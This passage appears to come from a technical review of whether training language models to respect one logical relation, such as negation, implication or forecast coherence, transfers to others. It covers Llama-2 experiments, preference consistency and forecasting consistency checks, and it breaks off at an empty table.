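The shift toward "neutral" may also have been correct. Li and colleagues sampled the captions at random from the same topic, so most pairs probably are neutral, and they expected the increase. Their accuracy figures don't show whether it went too far, because the labelled test sets contain the three labels in equal numbers. They also report that without any labelled data, the two losses can push every prediction to "neutral". A control model trained to call more caption pairs neutral, without any symmetry loss, would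 have shown how much of the transfer the shift doesn't explain. The experiment shows that symmetry training reduces transitivity violations, but not that it teaches the model anything about transitivity.

### Negation and implication in Llama-2

Calanzone and colleagues trained on each of two relations separately, which tests transfer in both directions. They used BeliefBank, which contains simple statements about animals, plants and other things, each labeled true or false, and general rules such as "if it is a bird, it is an animal". They trained on 1,072 statements about seven entities, including an albatross, a daffodil and a computer. They tested on 12,636 statements about 85 other entities, and the rules applied to these statements in 169,913 places.

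They trained three versions of Llama-2 7B with the semantic loss. They trained the negation version on the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, but its loss didn't include which one was true. They trained the implication version on the implication rules and the known truth of each "if" part. The joint version's loss combined the implication, the known truth of the "if" part, and the negation rule for both statements. For comparison, they also trained a model on the truth labels in the ordinary way.

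The table shows how consistent each model's answers are with one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. For implication, the score is the share of rules the model followed, counting only those whose "if" part it affirmed. Factual accuracy is an F1 score, which penalizes both accepting false statements and missing true ones. Each figure is an average over four pairs of answer words, such as "yes" and "no".

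| Training | Negation | Implication | Reverse implication | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Truth labels only | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Negation | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Implication | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Training on negation cut the implication score from 0.45 to 0.14, and training on implication cut the negation score from 0.34 to 0.01. Only the version trained on both relations scored well on both.

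Calanzone and colleagues nonetheless describe the great majority of their results as "positive transfer". Besides the two main relations, they count factual accuracy, reverse implication, and versions of the scores in which the database decides whether the "if" part holds. Most scores do rise on this wider count, but the percentages in the text do not always match the table. They write that negation training improved factual accuracy by 19%, whereas the table shows a fall from 0.27 to 0.22. They also write that implication training made the model less self-consistent on reverse implication, but the table shows a small rise in self-consistency.

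The reverse implication scores are hard to use. As printed, the formula counts a violation when a model rejects "it is not an animal" and accepts "it is not a bird", which are the correct answers for a dog. The scores also depend heavily on which pair of answer words is used. The implication model scored 0.07 with two of the four pairs and 0.96 with the other two, although its other scores barely changed.

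### What the two models learned to answer

The negation model's performance looks considerably different in the results for each pair of answer words, which Calanzone and colleagues give in an appendix. The arrows show its scores before and after training.

| Answer words | Negation | Implication | Factual accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| true / false | 0.41 → 0.92 | 0.30 → 0.28 | 0.44 |
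| yes / no | 0.43 → 1.00 | 0.29 → 0.28 | 0.44 |
| correct / incorrect | 0.45 → 0.01 | 0.52 → 0.00 | 0.00 |
| right / wrong | 0.05 → 0.00 | 0.67 → 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training worked almost perfectly on negation and left implication unchanged when the answer labels were "true" and "false" or "yes" and "no". These are probably the two pairs used in training, since the paper mentions two sets of training labels. With the other two pairs, the model's factual accuracy was zero and it gave a statement and its negation the same answer almost every time, so it seems to have rejected everything. A model that never affirms the "if" part of a rule cannot break the rule, so the implication scores of 0.00 probably mean only that there were no cases to count. The fall in the averages from 0.45 to 0.14 is therefore weak evidence on whether learning negation damages implication.

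Even the good negation scores may not reflect knowledge of the facts. In one run, an untrained model given two worked examples in the prompt appears to have affirmed every statement. It scored 0.44 on factual accuracy and 0.28 on implication, the same as the negation model with its two good answer pairs. The negation model therefore seems to have learned to affirm every plain statement and reject every statement containing "not". This rule satisfies the negation loss without any knowledge of birds or computers, which may be why implication did not improve.

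The implication model's failure is different because the model did distinguish true statements from false ones. Always answering "yes" would not have given it a high implication score, since many rules do not have a positive conclusion. It scored 0.98 to 0.99 on implication with all four answer pairs, while the run that affirmed everything scored 0.28. It also judged 85 unfamiliar entities with a factual accuracy of 0.98 to 0.99.

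The negation score of 0.00 to 0.01 means that the model gave almost every statement and its negation the same answer, whether the statement was true or false. The simplest explanation is that it ignored the word "not". It was not simply saying "yes" to every negated statement, because it would then have passed the negation check for every false statement, by rejecting "a computer is a bird" and accepting "a computer is not a bird". Most statements in the data are false, so its score would have been well above one half.

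Untrained models have a milder form of this weakness. Yoon and colleagues found that when models change their answer to a negated question, they usually choose a sensible alternative, but they change it less often when the original answer is also the one they tend to give to negated questions. Yoon and colleagues describe the mechanism for handling negation as present but brittle. Training on thousands of sentences in which "not" never mattered may have weakened it further. Ordinary training on truth labels also lowered the negation score, from 0.34 to 0.10, so the loss is not specific to the implication rule.

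The comparison between the two versions is also uneven. Only the implication version received facts, so its score of 0.99 partly reflects factual knowledge. This makes the collapse on negation more informative, because the model had the knowledge needed to answer the negated questions but did not use it.

The published paper's average of 0.48 for negation training appears to contradict the 0.96 that Calanzone and colleagues reported for the same test in their 2024 preprint. The preprint averaged only the two answer pairs on which the model did well (0.92 and 1.00), while the published version also included the two on which it scored almost zero. Calanzone and colleagues warned in the preprint that gains do not always carry over from one answer format to another. They attributed the implication model's "notably low" negation scores to the lack of negated facts in its training, and they did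 not claim that negation and implication helped each other.

The joint version avoided both failures. Its loss included known facts, which penalized affirming every plain statement, and negated sentences, which penalized ignoring "not". Its negation score stayed between 0.76 and 0.91 with all four answer pairs, including the two on which the negation model had failed. But its factual accuracy was lower, at 0.75 instead of 0.98, and so was its implication score, at 0.76 instead of 0.99. Joint training gave similar results for the newer Llama-3.1 8B, raising its negation score from 0.42 to 0.80 and its implication score from 0.54 to 0.76. The joint version's good score on reverse implication would not count as transfer even with a better formula, because negation and implication together entail reverse implication.

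Calanzone and colleagues advise practitioners to train on the relations the task requires and, when in doubt, on all of them together. They give this advice after a test on chains of implications, where training on negation alone did not help. This advice fits the matrix better than their remarks on positive transfer do, because a user who could count on transfer would not need to know the relations in advance.

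### Consistent preferences

The same questions arise when a language model compares things instead of judging statements, for example when it decides which of two summaries is better. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured three properties of such preferences in *Aligning with Logic*. *Transitivity* here means that the model's preferences among five summaries contain no cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Order consistency* means that the choice does not depend on which summary comes first in the prompt. *Negation consistency* means that the model picks the other summary when asked which is worse.

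Their training method cleans up the training data instead of using a consistency loss. They took 14,800 human comparisons of summaries and flipped 10% of them at random to imitate careless annotators. They then ranked the summaries by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, and generated a new set of comparisons from the ranking. This removed every cycle and every conflict between the two display orders, and doubled the number of comparisons. A final version added the same comparisons with the question reversed. They trained Llama-3 8B on each version and tested it on 200 examples.

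| Training data | Transitivity | Order | Negation | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Noisy comparisons | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% | 70.3% |
| Repaired comparisons | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% | 70.1% |
| Repaired and reversed comparisons | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% | 69.7% |

The repaired data enforces transitivity and order consistency together, and no model was trained on either one alone, so this is not a full crossed experiment. Training on the pair did not transfer to negation. The negation score fell slightly, from 63.8% to 60.8%, and rose only when the training data included reversed questions. The same happened in a second experiment on ranking documents for search queries, where negation consistency went from 64.7% to 63.1%, then to 85.5% once the data included reversed questions.

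The failure is notable because a model that had formed a single ranking of the summaries, and understood "worse" as the opposite of "better", would have passed the negation test without further training. After the repaired training, the model's score on negation was closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to full consistency, while it got the other two relations right more than 90% of the time.

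Training on the noisy comparisons, a tenth of which were wrong, produced most of the gain in transitivity and order consistency, raising them by 10.8 and 18.2 points. Repairing the data added only 3.5 and 2.8 points. The repaired set was also larger, so Liu, Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal amounts of data. Repair then added 3.9 points to transitivity and 9.3 to order consistency, and negation again barely changed, from 60.9% to 61.7%. Learning the task better seems to make a model's comparisons more consistent in general, but not enough for it to handle a reversed question.

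A high transitivity score can also reflect a preference for one position, because the test compares each pair of summaries in only one display order when it looks for cycles. A model that always chose the first summary would score 100% on transitivity and zero on order consistency. Before this training, Mistral-7B scored 95.1% on transitivity for summaries but only 59.9% on order and 51.2% on negation, which a strong preference for one position could partly explain. This concern does not apply to the trained Llama models, because their order scores rose too.

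Models also had trouble with negation in other studies. In Gu and Chen's tests, which involved no consistency training, GPT-5.4 scored 50% on families with stacked negations, compared with 84% on families built around common fallacies about "if" and 86% on propositional logic. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on forecasting questions improved most consistency checks but made negation worse. These results make negation a demanding held-out relation, and a study that doesn't test it may leave out the relation most likely to show a failure.

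### Training on one logical form

The most direct recent test trained models on one way of stating a rule and tested them on others. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, wrote 1,500 training problems in which a model had to derive a conclusion from facts and "if, then" rules. They then rewrote the rules of 900 test problems in three equivalent forms:

- *Material implication* turns "if Carlos is good at soccer, he joins the club" into "Carlos is not good at soccer or he joins the club".
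- *Double negation* inserts two negations that cancel out.
- *De Morgan's laws* exchange "and" and "or" under a negation, so that "not both" becomes "at least one is not".

Each rewritten problem has the same answer as the original, so any change in the model's answer is an inconsistency. Ordinary training on "if, then" rules left many of these. After training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards only the final answer, Llama-3.1 8B got 70.2% of the original problems right but only about 61% of the rewritten ones. It changed its answer on roughly a third of the problems when they were rewritten.

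Liu, Dong and colleagues then added a module that receives the logical structure of each problem directly. A program converts the rules into a *decision diagram*, a branching chart of which facts decide the answer. Logically equivalent rules produce the same diagram as long as the facts are kept in a fixed order. A small network turns the diagram into a vector, which the language model uses as it reads the text. They trained that network only on problems with "if, then" rules. The table shows how often Llama-3.1 8B changed its answer on the rewritten problems, without and with the module. PPO is another reinforcement learning method.

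| Training method | Material implication | Double negation | De Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 25.7% → 20.1% | 18.4% → 14.2% | 17.9% → 13.1% |
| PPO | 31.5% → 15.3% | 29.7% → 15.9% | 32.0% → 15.9% |
| GRPO | 38.1% → 19.9% | 32.5% → 20.1% | 34.7% → 22.4% |

The module reduced inconsistency on all three untrained forms, and by more than a third with both reinforcement learning methods. It also raised accuracy on the rewritten problems, for instance from 60.0% to 64.7% on the De Morgan version with GRPO. However, much of this generalization comes from outside the language model. The conversion program already treats the forms as equivalent and gives the model the same diagram for the original and rewritten problems, so the model does not have to discover the connection. The results also don't include the model before any training, so it is unclear whether training on "if, then"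 rules alone made the model more or less consistent on the other forms.

Still, a further test suggests that access to the logical structure is not enough. When Liu, Dong and colleagues wrote out the same diagram as text in the prompt, a model trained on worked examples changed its answer on 21.3% of problems with a mixture of rewritten rules, slightly more than the 19.0% without any diagram. The version with the vector changed its answer on 15.8%. The improvement came from giving equivalent problems a shared internal input and training the model to use it. A consistency loss on answers doesn't supply a shared input and has to produce one indirectly.

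Answer shifts like those in the BERT and Llama-2 experiments still occur with current training methods. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes training for judge models, which decide whether something meets a set of written rules. The training rewarded a judge when its verdict on a whole set of rules agreed with its verdicts on the individual rules. Qwen3-8B became much more consistent on new scenarios, and its verdicts on individual rules changed little, but after training it almost always answered "yes" for whole sets of rules. The larger Gemma-4-31B also became more consistent, without answering "yes" almost every time.

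## Forecasting models tested on ten relations at once

The crossed experiments on BERT and Llama-2 covered only two or three relations each. Paleka and colleagues tested forecasting models on all ten probability checks, from negation to expected evidence, so they could see how correcting forecasts to satisfy one relation affected consistency on the others.

The test questions ask about events after the models' training data ends. They include 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and others that a language model wrote from news articles. GPT-4o then combined questions into compound ones, such as whether, before 2028, the United States will pass a certain law on AI and Canada will adopt a national AI policy. Further model calls removed compound questions with the wrong meaning and pairs of questions with no sensible connection, such as one about an election and one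 about a weightlifting record. Forecasters answered each question in a separate call, without access to their other answers. Most forecasters answered 500 groups of questions for each check.

### Inconsistency as a guaranteed profit

The main measure treats the forecaster's probabilities as starting prices in a simulated market. A trader can move the price of a statement from q to p. The market then pays the trader ln(p/q) dollars if the statement is true and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) dollars if it is false. A negative amount is a loss. The inconsistency score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

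Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to "the bill passes" and 0.6 to "the bill does not pass". The trader moves the prices to p and 1 − p, so that they sum to 1. The two trades together earn

$$\begin{aligned}\text{if the bill passes:}\quad & \ln\frac{p}{0.5} + \ln\frac{p}{0.4} = \ln\frac{p^2}{0.2}\\ \text{if it does not:}\quad & \ln\frac{1-p}{0.5} + \ln\frac{1-p}{0.6} = \ln\frac{(1-p)^2}{0.3}\end{aligned}$$

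The guaranteed profit is largest at p ≈ 0.449, where the two amounts are equal at about 0.010. Paleka and colleagues chose their violation threshold of 0.01 to match this example. A forecast of 0.6 for the negated statement implies 0.4 for the statement, and the new price of 0.449 is the midpoint between 0.5 and 0.4 in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

The profit is also a gain in accuracy. The logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The market's payments are differences in that score, so the adjusted pair of forecasts scores 0.010 better than the original pair whatever happens. Only the pair's total score is guaranteed to improve. If the bill passes, the adjusted forecast of 0.449 is worse than the original 0.5, but the gain on the negated question outweighs the loss.

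Scores from different studies are not directly comparable. Andrews and Sarkar fix the prices and limit the total stake to one unit, and under their rules the same pair of forecasts scores 0.05. Paleka and colleagues also use a second, "frequentist" measure. It tests whether a gap between answers is too large to be sampling noise for a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and reports how often an event occurs.

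### Repairing answers with ArbitrageForecaster

The trader's corrected prices suggest a way to repair a forecaster. Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster that handles each question in three steps:

1. It uses a language model to write related questions, such as the negation of the original.
2. It asks the underlying forecaster for a probability for each question separately.
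3. It computes the prices that give the trader the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the price for the original question.

For the bill, ArbitrageForecaster would answer 0.449. Its answers can still be inconsistent, because it builds a new group of questions for each question it answers. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two numbers to answer the original question and the last two to answer the paraphrase, so it returns about 0.55 and 0.65.

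Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the program to its own output for up to four rounds. They proved that the violations shrink to zero if the answers settle at values strictly between 0 and 1 and the related questions come from the same fixed procedure. Negation suits this method well because negating a question twice roughly restores the original.

One round with all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini. Because of the cost, Paleka and colleagues tried only negation, paraphrase, the two together, and expected evidence. Expected evidence cannot be applied to its own output, since a condition inside another condition has no clear meaning in probability theory. They instead applied it up to four times in a row, with a new related question each time.

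ArbitrageForecaster adjusts a model's answers without changing its parameters, so it can affect the other checks only through arithmetic on those answers. The results are therefore not cross-relation transfer in the strict sense, and they do not show how a model trained on the repaired answers would behave. Paleka and colleagues proposed such training but did not try it.

### What happened to the other checks

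The table shows average violations for GPT-4o-mini on the questions from news articles, before any adjustment and after four rounds of each kind. The last row gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Check | No adjustment | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
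|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Consequence | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Or | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| And-or | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
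| Double conditional | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Average | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each kind of adjustment reduced violations of its own check. Adjusting on negation cut the average negation violation from 0.036 to 0.004, and the share of pairs above the threshold from 43% to 9%. But it made the model much less consistent on five other checks. The share of "and" groups above the threshold rose from 20% to 65%, and the average violation over all ten checks increased with every round. The forecasts also became less accurate.

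Adjusting on expected evidence reduced the average violation on all ten checks and improved the Brier score. But the share of negation pairs whose violation exceeded the threshold rose from 43% to 53%, so the model must have made fewer large errors and more small ones. It still failed the conditional check in 87% of cases, down from 88%.

Paleka and colleagues conclude that repairing one check does not reliably improve the others or the accuracy of the forecasts. The four adjustments affected the other checks very differently. Adjusting on expected evidence improved all nine other checks, and adjusting on paraphrase improved eight, but adjusting on negation improved only four. Success on the repaired check did not predict how the other checks would change. The experiment covers one model from 2024, and the smallest differences in the table may be noise.

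### Why negation and expected evidence behave differently

The loss of accuracy most likely came from poor extra answers, though the study did not test this. Adjusting on negation averages the original forecast with the one implied by the negated question, and GPT-4o-mini probably forecast negated questions worse than plain ones. A model that ignored "not" completely might give 0.1 to both a statement and its negation. The negation then implies 0.9 for the statement, and averaging 0.1 and 0.9 in log-odds gives 0.5. ArbitrageForecaster would turn every such forecast into 50%, which satisfies negation but is useless. A milder drift towards 50% would explain the loss of accuracy. It would also fit the higher violations on the "but", conditional and double conditional checks, because a constant 50% forecast fails all three.

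Drift towards 50% is probably not the whole explanation, though. Under the study's formula, a forecaster who always answers 50% would score 0.069 on the conditional check, about half of the 0.131 in the table. Such a forecaster would also pass the "and" and "and-or" checks, which got worse. All five checks that got worse include a question of the form "A and B", and none of the others do. Adjusting on negation therefore probably raised the probabilities of "A and B" questions more than those of their parts.

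For example, suppose a model gives 0.3 to A, 0.7 to "not A", 0.15 to "A and B" and 0.4 to "not both A and B". Given the 0.15, the last number should be 0.85. Adjusting the forecasts to satisfy the negation check leaves A at 0.3 but raises "A and B" to 0.34, which makes A and B together more probable than A alone.

Expected evidence uses a different kind of extra answer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.40 that a town will shrink, 0.5 that its factory will close, 0.8 that the town will shrink if the factory closes, and 0.3 that it will shrink if the factory stays open. The last three numbers imply a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 that the town will shrink, and the adjusted forecast lies between 0.40 and 0.55. The 0.55 is in effect a second estimate from the same model, and averaging several imperfect estimates usually reduces error.

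The results for paraphrase support this reading. Adjusting on paraphrase only averages the answers to two wordings, and it also improved accuracy. Most of the benefit from expected evidence came from the first round, which brought the Brier score to 0.172 and the average violation to 0.021. If averaging explains the gains, they may have little to do with the logical relation. Testing this would have required a control that averaged repeated answers without using any relation.

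### Reconciling forecasts by reading the reasons

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They gave GPT-5.1 web search and collected its forecasts on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. For each question, another model wrote the negation, a set of exhaustive alternatives where possible, and a chain of nested events, such as winning an election by at least 5% and by at least 1%. GPT-5.1 answered each of these separately and gave its reasons.

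Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, to read the whole group of forecasts and reasons and produce a new forecast for each question. Its loss gave roughly equal weight to the Brier score, violations of the three relations, and distance from GPT-5.1's original forecasts. The table compares this model with other ways of adjusting the forecasts, with results given as percentage changes from GPT-5.1's originals. Partition violations cover both negations and exhaustive alternatives.

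| Method | Brier score | Partition violations | Nesting violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest change that makes the answers consistent | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Averaging ten runs improved accuracy and roughly halved the violations without using any logical relation. The gains from expected evidence in the earlier study were similar, at 6.5% in the Brier score and 43% in average violations. The studies use different models and measures, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but gains of this size evidently do not require a logical relation.

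The two methods that removed every violation were less accurate than the trained model, and one made the forecasts worse than before. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the forecasts are 0.40 for winning by at least 1% and 0.50 for winning by at least 5%. The smallest change that makes them consistent sets both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, this change makes the first forecast, which was correct, wrong. The numbers alone do not show which forecast has better support, but the reasons given for them might. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasons from the trained model, its improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%.

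The trained model also improved forecasts for negated questions by 20%, about twice its gain on the original questions. This suggests that GPT-5.1's forecasts for negated questions had more room for improvement, which would fit the explanation for GPT-4o-mini's losses. However, the study doesn't measure transfer between relations, because the training penalized violations of all three relations tested.

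### Training against the trader

Dragonevskiy changed the model's parameters by using the trader's profit as a training loss. The training cut the guaranteed profit on negation about a hundredfold. Half the runs had settled into uninformative answers, so Dragonevskiy added a calibration term to prevent this by tying the model's probabilities to known facts. With this term, training met every success criterion fixed in advance without reducing the model's accuracy on other tasks.

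A control run used the calibration term without the trader and cut the profit on negation by a factor of about 2.4. Most of the improvement on negation therefore came from the trader, though learning to give better probabilities also made the model more consistent.

### Training to forecast well

Training for accuracy alone can also change consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes OpenForecaster, an eight-billion-parameter model made by training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning to forecast well. The training used about 52,000 questions based on news reports, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. For the news questions, the model gives an answer and the probability that it is right. The reward combines a version of the Brier score with credit for a correct answer, and does not depend on whether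 answers to related questions are consistent.

The researchers then ran the ten checks on yes-or-no questions about events up to 2028. The table shows the average violation under the trader measure, followed by the percentage change under each measure.

| Check | Before | After | Change, trader measure | Change, frequentist measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% | +37% |
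| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% | −17% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% | −39% |
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% | −42% |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% | +28% |
| And-or | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% | −9% |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% | −14% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% | −2% |
| Double conditional | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% | +1% |
| Expected evidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% | −19% |
| Average | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% | −4% |

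The paper's main text reports overall improvements of 44% and 19%, but the averages in its table give 15% and 4%. Without negation, the average of the other nine checks falls by 25% under the trader measure, so negation alone cancels much of the gain.

The decline on negation may come from the form of the training questions. In most of them, the model stated its confidence in its own answer, not the probability of "yes". A model that did the same on yes-or-no questions might give 0.8 to an event it considered 20% likely, because it was 80% confident in "no". It could also give 0.8 to the negated question, where its answer would be "yes". This is a guess, and it would not account for all the other changes.

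These results set a baseline for consistency training. If a model trained on one relation improves by 15% on the others, better forecasting alone could explain the gain.

### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues compared violations with Brier scores across their forecasters, built from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%. Since lower is better for both numbers, a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

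| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks were the most dependable indicators of accuracy, perhaps partly because a forecaster cannot pass them by hedging near 50%, as it can with the negation check. Negation was a poor indicator because its correlation with accuracy changed sign between the two sets of questions.

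Better models tend to do well on many tests, so some correlation between consistency and forecasting accuracy is unsurprising. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues also correlated the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test. These correlations were 0.55 for the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for those from news articles, only slightly below the correlations with consistency across all ten checks. With the frequentist measure, the correlations with consistency were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66.

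These correlations, like the one Andrews and Sarkar found, are across different models. Within GPT-4o-mini, adjusting forecasts to satisfy the expected evidence check improved accuracy, although violations of that check correlated only weakly with accuracy across models.

### Inconsistency in newer models

In 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini exceeded the violation threshold on 52% of negation pairs from the news questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o-mini, so reasoning before answering did not eliminate inconsistency.

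In 2026 measurements, models still often violated logical relations when they answered questions separately. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that models were less confident on the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common methods for improving calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rates, did not change this. Dragonevskiy's calibration term did reduce negation violations, but it was part of training, so the effect of calibration may depend on how a method changes the probabilities.

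Yuan and colleagues report an average squared negation error of 0.047 for GPT-5.1 with web search, which means its probabilities for an event and its negation typically missed a sum of 1 by about 22 percentage points. The trained model missed by about 7 points. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), however, cites near-perfect agreement between GPT-5's answers to yes-or-no questions and its answers to their complements. Web search may explain some of the difference, because GPT-5.1 searched separately for each question and could find different articles for an event and its negation.

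Models are much more consistent when related questions share a chat. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether three models' forecasts on ForecastBench questions followed three rules: the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives sum to 1, a narrower event is never more probable than a broader one, and two descriptions of the same event receive the same probability. When each question had its own chat, a bettor could guarantee a profit in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a chat, this fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These rates don't measure the size of the profit.

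Andrews and Sarkar found the same effect with GPT-OSS-120B and 14 events about a stock's next-day return. Asking about all 14 in one request reduced the guaranteed profit almost to the level of rounding error. Averaging five separate answers to each question helped much less. The inconsistency was mostly stable, with 95% of the answers identical across the five runs, so averaging had little noise to remove.

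These results suggest that current models can apply the rules when the related answers are in context. Filbry and colleagues attribute the failures across chats to the lack of a persistent common representation, which consistency training would have to provide.

Separate answers are also sensitive to irrelevant details in the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar added a note in which the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. They used the same note for every event, including events that could not all have a probability near 70%. It was one of the two additions that increased inconsistency most.

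## Transfer of a trained relation to new facts, wordings and domains

A model that has learned to respect a logical relation usually still respects it on questions about new facts. The gain in consistency shrinks when the questions come from a different dataset, and it can vanish when their form changes. These tests show how closely the gain is tied to the training material, but not whether it extends to other relations.

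### New animals under the same rules

Calanzone and colleagues ran their first experiment on Macaw-Large, a small version of the model that failed the magpie questions. They trained it with the semantic loss on facts about adders, albatrosses, ants, apes, computers, cypresses and daffodils, and tested it on 85 other things. For comparison, they trained another copy in the ordinary way on the truth labels of the same facts. The implication score again counts only rules whose "if" part the model affirmed.

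| Training | Implication, seven training things | Implication, 85 new things | Factual accuracy, 85 new things |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Truth labels only | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Semantic loss | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The model's consistency barely dropped on new material. The model also beat ConCoRD, which uses a logic solver to correct the untrained model's answers and reached 0.91.

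The copy trained on truth labels is a weak baseline, however. About 90% of the facts in the data are false, and this copy learned to call nearly everything false, which explains its accuracy of 0.03. When Calanzone and colleagues used three quarters of the full training set, including facts that appear only as conclusions of rules, ordinary training and the semantic loss both scored 0.98. With enough facts in training, the model didn't need the semantic loss to be consistent about them.

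The model's factual knowledge carried over to new things less well than its consistency did. Its factual accuracy on the "if" parts of the rules was 0.98 for things in the training set and 0.79 for new ones. It sometimes failed to recognize that a new animal was a bird, but once it had called something a bird, it nearly always accepted what the rule implied.

The test mostly reused rules from training. The data contains 2,224 general rules, such as "if it is a bird, it is an animal". Applying them gave 14,005 specific cases for the seven training things and 169,913 for the 85 test things. That is about 2,000 cases per thing in both sets, so training must have covered roughly nine tenths of the rules. A patch that worked as a template, applying the same rules to new things, would therefore have passed the test.

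Larger models' scores dropped more on new things than smaller models' scores did. When Llama-2 7B was trained on negation and implication together, it scored 0.85 on negation for the things used in training and 0.82 for new ones. Its implication score dropped from 0.84 to 0.76, and its factual accuracy from 0.86 to 0.75.

### How similar the training and test facts were

Calanzone and colleagues suspect the transfer depends on how similar the training and test facts are, and tried to measure that similarity. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

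The paper includes a colour chart of how similar the 85 test things are to the seven training things, but no check of whether the model did better on the more similar ones. Of the 85, 76 are animals or classes of animals and nine are plants. The training set had four animals, two plants and a computer. Since the test covers only animals and plants, both already in the training set, the experiment doesn't show transfer to a new domain.

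They also compared the 1,072 training facts with 2,635 statements from EntailmentBank, a collection of science explanations that they used to test longer inferences. The similarity between a training fact and its closest EntailmentBank statement exceeded 0.80 for 41% of the training facts, 0.85 for 22% and 0.90 for only 2%.

We can learn little from these figures about how far the model had to generalize, because they measure the share of training facts with a close neighbour in the test set, whereas transfer depends on the share of test statements with a close neighbour in training. One test sentence such as "a bird is an animal" could be the nearest neighbour of hundreds of training facts while most of the test set resembled none of them. The method also averages the embeddings of all the words in a sentence, so "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird" probably get nearly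 identical embeddings. Calanzone and colleagues say it is unclear whether such similarities reflect the features of meaning they were looking for.

Generalizing by similarity can also produce errors. Calanzone and colleagues hope, for example, that a model trained on "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly" will infer that a cockerel can fly too, but cockerels can barely fly and penguins can't fly at all.

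### From a class to its members

Calanzone and colleagues also tested whether a model applies what it has learned about a class to its subclasses. They took facts from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge, and trained Llama-2 7B on 1,227 rules about humans, dogs, cats, mammals, cars and boats. The loss again combined negation and implication. They then tested the model on 432 subclasses, using only facts that a subclass shares with its parent.

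| Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
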